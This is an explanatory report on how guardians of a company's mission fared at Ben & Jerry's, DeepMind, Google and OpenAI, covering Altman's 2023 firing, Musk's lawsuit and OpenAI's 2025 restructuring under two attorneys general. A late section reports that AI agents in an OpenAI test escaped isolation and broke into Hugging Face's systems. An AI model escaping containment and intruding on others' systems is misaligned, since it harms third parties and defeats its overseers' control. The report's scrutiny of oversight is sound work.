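On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" gave the Class I directors and the foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The dismissed claims covered most of the alleged censorship, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026).

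The directors had warned in their brief that this reading would leave Unilever to police itself. Ben & Jerry's could in theory still sue over a breach of the agreement, but its chief executive works for Magnum. The right to sue that the spokesman described in 2000 did not help the nine-seat majority that was supposed to protect the mission.

The directors kept some of their claims. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules, so a court may yet decide whether Magnum was entitled to impose the term limit. They can also sue on their own behalf over missed settlement payments of $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for the almond farmers. The payment claims probably survived because the directors had signed the settlement themselves, as an opposing party.

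Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Their backgrounds are in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also signaled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly and that the dispute was about whether the brand would still "take stands that not everybody agrees with". A company spokesperson replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the right governance under the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

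Directors were meant to choose their own successors permanently, but the old directors did not choose the new ones, so that arrangement has been broken unless a court rules otherwise. The new directors may still be independent. The foundation had warned in July that its operations were at risk without Magnum's money. Harvey (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* that Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation.

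Mittal also sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, and both companies are trying to get the case dismissed. In September Magnum called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

### Can guardians do too much?

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares will all push for profit. Fried and Reiter, of Harvard, worry that guardians will do too much. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but nobody can write a similar incentive for "benefiting society", which is too open-ended to measure. And if guardians choose their own successors, no one can replace them for bad judgment. Fried and Reiter therefore warn of "double trouble", in which guardians could impose large costs on investors and still damage the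 cause they are meant to serve.

They count three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think the first two have already had double trouble. At OpenAI, this happened when the board fired Altman in 2023 and then lost most of its own members. They think Anthropic has been safer for investors because of its failsafe, but admit that the failsafe also makes the guardians less able to protect anyone.

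Ben & Jerry's is their main example. They argue that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, faced lawsuits and divestment, and eventually got rid of the brand. The directors wanted to stop the ice cream being sold in the settlements, but Zinger can now sell it there forever. Fried told *Fortune* that the directors could do "whatever they wanted", regardless of the damage to Unilever, and were very hard to remove (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

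This is a serious argument, and the directors did misjudge their position. They announced the decision almost eighteen months before the license expired, which gave Unilever plenty of time to arrange an alternative. They also took a position that many American states were legally bound to oppose. An independent board with limited powers needs to consider how the owner will respond.

But the evidence that investors were harmed is weaker than it looks. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, but they also mention disappointing financial results, and the headline of the article they cite gives rising commodity prices as the cause. Gioino's larger figure of $20 billion to $26 billion covers the following months, which included Unilever's unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business in January 2022. The states' pension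 funds sold almost $1 billion in holdings, but they sold them to other investors, so the money did not come from Unilever. The boycott surely cost Unilever something, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the company's other problems.

It is also odd to blame only the directors for their mission's failure. If Unilever had let Zinger's license expire, the sales would have ended or moved to a different arrangement, but they continue because Unilever transferred the rights over the board's objection. One could just as well conclude that the directors had too little power. If they mainly wanted Ben & Jerry's to have no part in the sales, they partly succeeded, because Zinger now sells under trademarks that he owns.

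"Answerable to nobody" does not describe these directors very well either, because Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the choice of chief executive, and Magnum emptied the board in a few weeks. Fried and Reiter respond that Magnum's move may be illegal, and that everyone treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. That is fair, but it makes the case a test of guardians with a narrow veto and a hostile owner. Their position was very different from that of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal control of the business.

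They also argue that the directors went beyond their mandate. The governing documents call the social mission "nonpartisan" and list priorities such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk. The directors answer that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on Cold War spending, the Gulf War and gay rights before Unilever bought it. The agreement lets the mission evolve as long as it stays consistent with its history, so both readings are possible. The agreement does not name anyone to settle such disagreements, which leaves them to a court.

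Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, but doesn't say for which side. The paper also calls Mittal "anti-Israel" without attributing the description to anyone else. These points don't make the argument wrong, but they are reasons not to treat the paper's history of the conflict as neutral.

The larger problem is that three companies are too few to support a general rule, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. Ben & Jerry's guardians also worked for about twenty years without an open breach, longer than OpenAI and Anthropic have existed. The case is good evidence that a badly designed veto can end in an expensive fight, but much weaker evidence of how often guardians fail.

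### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also had some leverage when Google bought their London laboratory in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to press reports at the time, they insisted on an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google never published the board's members, its rules or any of its decisions.

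It is still unclear what Google signed, because neither company has released the text. In 2019 *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*, reported that Google and DeepMind had made an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. It would reportedly put the ethics board in control of any artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that DeepMind built. If the magazine is right, Google promised a lot, but outsiders cannot tell who could enforce the agreement or who decides when a system is general enough. IBM had a similar difficulty with the word "mature" in its dispute over Istio.

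The founders evidently thought the board was insufficient, because they spent years asking for more. Suleyman writes in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that they wanted DeepMind to be a "global interest company" with an independent board of trustees. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had told employees at a 2017 retreat about a plan to separate from Google. According to the same report, Hassabis told employees in April 2021 that the talks were over, and an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

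Google had understandable reasons to refuse. It had bought the laboratory and was covering its losses, and in 2019 its parent company, Alphabet, wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Few owners would spend that much on research and then let independent trustees decide how to use it. But the founders could have predicted this in 2014, when they could still have turned Google down. By 2017 they had sold the company and needed Google's money and computers, so they could do little more than ask or resign.

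DeepMind did set up one outside panel that reported publicly. In 2016 it appointed unpaid reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals, and their annual reports included criticism. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its health team would move into Google. The panel was shut down, and its members had no say in whether it continued.

### Google's nine-day council

Google's next attempt at outside advice was even shorter-lived. On March 26, 2019, it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. Its members included academics, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

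More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender people and immigration. One academic withdrew. On April 4 Google dissolved the council before it met, saying it was "going back to the drawing board".

The council could only advise, so it probably would not have restrained Google much. But its closure shows how easily a company can end a body created only by an announcement. Google needed nobody's consent to close it, and the members had no contract or charter to rely on. The pressure to close it also came from employees who wanted stricter ethics, so Google was not simply silencing its critics.

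### A promise someone can sue over

Ben & Jerry's directors lost their seats and most of their lawsuit, but their signed agreement was still more useful than DeepMind's ethics board. They used it to influence the company for two decades and to win the 2022 settlement. Their lawsuits also put the merger agreement, the alleged threats and the disputed payments on the public record, and made Unilever defend its conduct before a judge. Google could let its talks with DeepMind fail without explaining itself to anyone.

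In both sales, the buyer ended up owning the company to which it had apparently made its promises. The founders of an AI laboratory could avoid this mistake by asking the buyer to sign with an outside trust that has its own money for lawyers, and by requiring the trust's consent to any change in the bylaws. A buyer might offer less on those terms or walk away, but Unilever accepted an independent board with no end date and still made the highest reported bid.

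## OpenAI's nonprofit control up to 2025, and who could enforce it

OpenAI's founders began with a charity in 2015 and later created a business under its control, whereas DeepMind's founders sold their laboratory first and kept asking for independent oversight afterward. OpenAI's structure meant that no investor owned the body meant to protect the mission. The nonprofit's board had far more legal power than the directors of Ben & Jerry's ever did. In November 2023 it used that power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job five days later.

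### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI started as a Delaware nonprofit corporation funded by donations. Its early backers included Altman, Elon Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes the purpose stated in OpenAI's founding certificate: to fund work on AI technology that "will benefit the public". The corporation would also seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", which left the board to decide when that was. The quoted passage does not mention safety. OpenAI made a stronger promise in its tax filings, which described its mission as building AI for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

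By 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees and expected to need billions of dollars for computing. In March OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff. Investors and employees could earn a return on their stakes up to a fixed cap, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

A cap that high would not affect anyone's decisions for a long time. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter calculates that Microsoft, which invested $13 billion, could have made $1.3 trillion before reaching a cap of 100 times its investment. OpenAI had said that later investors would get lower caps, so Microsoft's real limit may have been well below that. Still, $1.3 trillion is more than the value of the whole of OpenAI, which was $852 billion in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI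 avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

The nonprofit's control was more immediate. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) describe its structure in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. The nonprofit owned a small company that served as general partner of OpenAI LP. A general partner runs a limited partnership, while the investors have little role in managing it. That company also managed the next business down, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft held 49%. The nonprofit could therefore run the whole group, although Aprill, Loui and Horwitz infer from a tax filing that it owned no more than half of the business.

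The nonprofit's board could hire and fire the chief executive. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of directors could also remove a fellow director in writing, without a meeting or a warning. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts to investors and employees.

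OpenAI notified every investor and employee of all this. Its paperwork opened with a large purple box explaining that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI also advised investors in OpenAI LLC to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

But OpenAI did not promise to keep the structure. In its 2019 announcement, it committed itself "legally and personally" to the mission, but said "we may update our implementation as the world changes". Anyone who cared about the profit caps or the nonprofit's control therefore had to trust future directors to keep them.

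### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had nine members in early 2023, but three of them left that year. Of the remaining six, Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, ran the company. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Removing Altman would have taken five votes on a board of nine, but only four on a board of six.

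On Friday, November 17, the four told Altman by video call that he was fired. OpenAI said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers quit. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and much of its money, had received almost no notice.

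On Saturday, according to press reports, Microsoft and several investment firms pushed for Altman's return. One of the firms, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. *The Verge* reported that the directors agreed in principle to resign but then missed the deadline.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim leader, was now trying to bring Altman back, and she and two other executives wanted a new board. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. It had reportedly approached at least two other candidates, who said no. It had also contacted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined to discuss a deal that could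 have merged the companies.

By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team and was offering jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Eventually 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever also signed, and apologized for his part in the firing.

Under a deal reached on Tuesday night, Altman would return as chief executive, D'Angelo would stay on the board, and the other three directors would leave. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers would join. The departing directors kept Altman and Brockman from regaining their board seats and got Altman to accept an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI did not publish a written report of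 the investigation.

### Powers that worked and did not help

No rules changed during those five days, and investors had no vote. The directors used their powers to remove a chief executive and then to appoint one, which they did three times if Altman's return counts. They gave up control by using their power to choose new directors.

But the nonprofit's directors had no power over the staff or Microsoft's servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to them.

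Giving in was probably lawful as well. The directors owed their duty to the charity's purposes, and they could reasonably conclude that an OpenAI without staff would do nothing to advance them. Its former staff would have continued the same research at Microsoft, outside any charity's control. A court would have had trouble finding a breach of duty in either the firing or its reversal.

### Did money defeat the board?

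*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a 2017 paper by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales on how public companies lose their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company because it plans to make the company dirty and more profitable. No shareholder has enough votes to affect the outcome, so even those who would rather keep the company clean accept the offer. The directors expect this, so they make the company dirtier themselves to keep the bidder away.

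OpenAI had no scattered public shareholders, and its structure gave investors little power. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that this protected the mission from investors when the threat came from employees and Microsoft. OpenAI had paid both partly with a share of future profits, because it couldn't afford to pay for scarce engineers and computing entirely in cash. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they want profits, as shareholders do, but can also stop the company's work by withdrawing their labor or computing power.

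An earlier sale of employees' shares had valued OpenAI at $29 billion, so someone with $1 million in shares at that price could expect nearly $3 million from the sale at $86 billion. After the firing, some investors reportedly considered writing their OpenAI shares down to zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion. (The chapter describes this as a rise of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.) Aprill and colleagues likewise would have found the staff letter more persuasive if its signers had not been hoping to profit.

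The employees had enough leverage to beat the board, but it is harder to show that they used it because of their shares. If staff paid only in salary prefer a stable employer, as argued elsewhere in the chapter, they too would have hated their chief executive's sudden, unexplained removal. Some employees probably liked Altman, and Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. Signing the letter also carried little risk once almost everyone else had signed and Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

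The chapter also understates the threat ordinary investors posed to the mission by calling it "virtually nonexistent". In two later fundraising rounds, investors reportedly got the right to demand their money back, $26.6 billion in all, if OpenAI did not free itself from the nonprofit's control in time. They had no votes, but the prospect of having to repay that much would have given any board a strong reason to listen to them.

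The chapter suggests that AI companies could give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Somebody would have to measure safety, though, and it should not be a board that has already drifted from its mission. These shares also usually pay out after three years, while the worst dangers may take much longer to appear.

Another option is to raise money through unusual loans and pay staff in cash. One kind of loan needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, shrinking everyone else's stake. According to the chapter, though, few investors would want either. It concludes that people who believe AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

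### Or did the board defeat itself?

Another explanation is that the four directors handled the firing badly. They had no permanent successor ready, the interim CEO they appointed turned against them within two days, and one of the four had withdrawn support by Monday. Fried and Reiter count the episode as a case of guardians harming both investors and the mission, but it could equally be a case of poor planning.

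The board's worst mistake was probably not explaining why it fired Altman. Employees were told in an internal memo that the firing was not about "malfeasance", which made it even harder to understand. On November 29, a week after Altman's return, Toner wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability "to effectively supervise the company". She gave details only in May 2024, when she said that Altman had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had reported "psychological abuse".

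In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages for the board before it fired Altman, including internal messages that they said showed him repeatedly lying. The directors apparently had this evidence but gave the staff only one vague phrase as an explanation. The accusations may have been unfair, and WilmerHale's lawyers evidently did not think his conduct required his removal.

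The directors had reason to keep the plan secret before the vote. If Altman had heard about it, he could have rallied staff and investors, and one director's change of mind would have left the board tied at three to three. Sutskever's later reversal suggests the danger was real. But this does not explain the board's silence after the vote. It could have prepared a summary of its evidence for employees to read that evening, and could have waited until the share sale had closed and the staff had been paid.

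*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* partly accepts this explanation. The paper "can only speculate" about what happened, but says the directors may have misjudged their staff and Microsoft because they were so far removed from daily business.

A better-prepared board would probably have faced a shorter list of signatures. Preparation would have been less likely to stop Microsoft from offering everyone a job, since Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and stood to gain the team either way. The two explanations also reinforce each other, because employees with a lot of money at risk need a very good reason to accept a decision that endangers it, and this board gave them almost none. The explanations can't yet be tested separately, because no well-prepared board has fired a popular chief executive at an AI company whose staff own shares.

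### Who could go to court

In January 2024, Aprill and colleagues found few officials or agencies that could have stopped the new directors from abandoning the founding purpose. Delaware's attorney general had the clearest authority, but they describe the state as "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits. California's attorney general might protect assets located there, but Delaware was responsible for questions about who sat on the board. The federal tax authorities care whether a charity serves some valid charitable purpose, but much less about whether it is the original one.

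Directors might be able to sue, though Delaware gives that right to a charity's members. These are usually also its directors, and a board that has lost interest in the mission will not sue itself. The directors who had just lost their seats might have had a case, but Aprill and colleagues doubted that they would be willing to fight again.

Anyone who sued would also need a specific complaint. It is much easier to prove that a charity sold an asset too cheaply than that a company is releasing products a little faster than its mission allows.

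### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued anyway. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44 million, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He had left the board in February 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, and that August he filed the case that went to trial in federal court in Oakland.

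Two of Musk's claims against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI reached trial. He argued that they had breached a charitable trust by turning a charity into a moneymaking business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves in the process. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted Altman removed from the board and OpenAI's for-profit status ended. He also sought damages, which The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion.

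Delaware law does not let donors such as Musk sue a charity's directors for neglecting their duties, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter notes. Delaware courts generally treat a gift to a charitable corporation as an outright gift, which the corporation may spend on any of its charitable purposes. A gift made on specific terms can create a trust with tighter limits, so much depended on what Musk and OpenAI had agreed when he donated. OpenAI's lawyers said he had donated without conditions.

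OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt also questioned Musk's motives, telling the jury that Musk sued only after he "didn't get his way at OpenAI". Musk had founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. In February 2025, while the case was pending, a group he led offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and Altman rejected the offer. A rival such as Musk can afford a long lawsuit and has a strong incentive to bring one, but winning might help his company more than the public.

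In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Because of that finding, they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day, May 18, 2026, and dismissed the claims as "untimely". She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's view, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

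Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested the appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the question of when Musk should have known enough to sue is largely factual.

The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises, whether Musk's gifts created a trust, or when a donor may enforce one. It neither vindicated OpenAI's conduct nor established that donors have no rights.

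### A time limit on slow change

The time limit was three years, and Musk filed the federal case more than five years after OpenAI publicly announced its capped-profit company. He testified that he had waited because he believed Altman's reassurances, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. The jurors unanimously rejected his argument that the three years should start later.

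Time limits like this protect people from defending decisions after memories have faded, but they work badly when a mission erodes slowly. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and would receive all profits above the cap. By the time he had a stronger case, it was too late to sue. To avoid this problem, a donor needs a written agreement that names specific acts, such as removing a profit cap, so that each one clearly counts as a breach on the day it happens.

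The trial put a lot of evidence on the public record, including Brockman's personal journal and testimony about the 2023 firing. Ben & Jerry's directors got a similar benefit from their lawsuits. Making the OpenAI evidence public took a plaintiff who could pay for years of litigation, and he won no order against OpenAI.

### What an attorney general can do that a donor cannot

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, points out that Musk and Altman used a corporate lawsuit to fight over how to build AI, rather than taking the question to Congress or the public. An attorney general can raise the same legal issues without having donated to the charity, and cannot be accused of running a competing laboratory.

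An attorney general can also act before a change takes effect. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a stake in it, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already examining the company, and either could have blocked the plan. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025, a year before the verdict in Musk's case, that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

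This power has limits too. An attorney general chooses which cases to pursue, may settle for less than a donor would want, and answers to voters who may care more about jobs at a large local company. Neither office could have done much for the directors in November 2023. An attorney general could have defended their right to fire Altman, but nobody disputed that right, and no court would have ordered 745 employees to keep working for them.

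## OpenAI under its agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, after more than a year of scrutiny by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, but the restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits. The two states agreed not to object in exchange for about twenty written commitments from OpenAI.

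The California Attorney General (2025) set out these commitments in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with very similar terms, summarized in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", and she hired the investment bank Moelis to help analyze the deal.

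In the memorandum, OpenAI made its promises to California's attorney general, who can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. This arrangement avoids the mistake in the Ben & Jerry's sale, where Unilever made its promises to a company it was about to own. But the memorandum's terms apply only to the attorney general and the nonprofit, so employees and donors probably can't enforce them.

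### Who decides what

On paper, the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee hold most of the important powers.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation's board alone |
| Remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board |
| Require safeguards or halt a release | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Change the company's mission, sell major assets or create most new shares that vote on directors | The company, with the Foundation's written approval |
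| Settle a disagreement over staff and resources for the Foundation | The Foundation's board |
| Decide which of the company's directors count as independent | The company's board |
| Change the committee's authority | The Foundation's board, after notifying the attorney general |
| Give up the shares that carry control | The Foundation's board |

The Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N stock, a special voting share. Its financial stake was about 26% when the deal closed, so without the Class N stock other investors could outvote it.

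Neither state can veto changes to this arrangement. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. If they find a problem, the attorney general still has to persuade OpenAI or a judge.

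The most unusual commitment is that OpenAI's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, and ignore stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance those interests against others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that includes lawyers from two advocacy groups, considers this commitment the most important concession the states won.

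OpenAI has not publicly defined what counts as a safety and security matter. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, took a broad view in an interview published by Fortune (2025), including "the entire swath of safety and security issues" as well as existential risks. Almost any launch date affects both safety and revenue. Directors have to ignore the revenue if they see the date as a safety decision, but consider it if they see the date as a business decision.

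The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which contains the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and help it. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but OpenAI has given little indication of how it would keep this promise.

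### A guardian with one large investment

The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it had $167 billion, nearly all of it in OpenAI equity and rights to more shares, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Not For Private Gain calculates that new investment in March 2026 may have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

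This is a real benefit of the restructuring, since the nonprofit can now spend money it might otherwise have waited decades to receive. It has started slowly, giving away about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 it set a goal of giving at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. Private foundations generally have to pay out 5% a year, but that rule doesn't apply to the nonprofit.

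The stake also gives the Foundation a strong interest in OpenAI's share price. If halting a release cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on paper, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The rule to consider only the mission covers the committee's members as well as the company's directors, which should help. Selling most of the shares would help more, because the Foundation would then have less to lose from a delay, and it could still keep its Class N control.

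### Nine people on both boards

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted ten directors on the Foundation's board. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chaired both. If the Foundation had considered replacing the company's whole board, nine of its ten directors would have been voting on their own removal.

One advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing, as the board that fired Altman in 2023 perhaps did not. Under the memorandum, directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their two sets of duties. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide the training.

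The states also required a second director who would serve only the Foundation, and gave OpenAI a year to find one. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both the Foundation's board and the company's, so neither qualified. It met the requirement on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

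Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on testing models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he still advises the government but will stay out of all its model evaluations and any matters involving OpenAI.

Christiano does not seem to have joined the board as a supporter of OpenAI's plans. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

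The website *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggested that OpenAI made it for publicity. OpenAI's motive won't matter much if Christiano does the job well. A bigger problem is that the other nine directors can still outvote the two who serve only the Foundation. Every other member of the committee also sits on the company's board.

### Who counts as independent

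A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and employees do not count as independent. Altman is the only employee on the board, so OpenAI easily meets that part of the test. Independent directors must also have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides whether a director has one, and it has not published its standard.

Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. Nubank and BNY are also customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares.

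Some ties between directors and OpenAI are hard to avoid, because OpenAI sells to so many businesses that most experienced executives probably work for a customer. But the board could recruit more people who are not running companies. It could also publish which directors it considers independent and why, so that outsiders could judge whether a customer's chief executive should count as independent.

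### Two requests to delay a model

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Under their agreements with OpenAI, the two attorneys general kept the committee inside the nonprofit and put in writing its power to halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

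The best evidence that the committee uses this power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said. He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

That is more than most of the bodies in earlier cases achieved. Meta's Oversight Board has never had the power to delay a change in Meta's rules, and Ben & Jerry's directors had to sue over a license. Kolter was also under oath. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what worried the committee. Both requests may predate the agreements, because the committee had existed for more than a year before they were made.

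OpenAI's lack of pushback is also ambiguous. The company may respect the committee's judgment, or the committee may so far have asked only for delays that do the company little harm. If the committee blocked the release of a finished model just before a competitor's launch, OpenAI's response would be a much better test.

Beyond its powers over releases, the committee oversees safety practices during development, and the memorandum requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has published neither this contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It had to give the contract to California's attorney general, so at least one outsider should be able to check what the committee can block.

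### What the committee knew in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee's authority over development might have prevented it, if the committee had known about the danger. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, three days after the agents crashed an internal server.

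It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI said afterward that the committee would oversee its investigation. By early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent security incidents, according to Sizov's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (2026).

Kolter's right to information may have been too narrow. He receives whatever the company regularly shares with its directors and any other safety information it gives them, so the right does not help him if engineers never report a problem to the company's board. If the committee knew about the earlier warnings and let the tests continue, its own judgment was the problem. Publishing the dates when the committee received each warning would settle whether it knew, without requiring OpenAI to reveal how the agents escaped.

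OpenAI's written safety rules were also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets the risk levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards, dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached the highest level, "critical". But it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training and testing until the work met stricter security rules.

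### A committee without visible staff

The committee's members are part-time directors, so they need people to read technical reports, question engineers and follow up on warnings. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive. A later announcement, *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*, advertised more than 20 jobs. The ones it described were in grantmaking, recruitment and programs such as Alzheimer's research.

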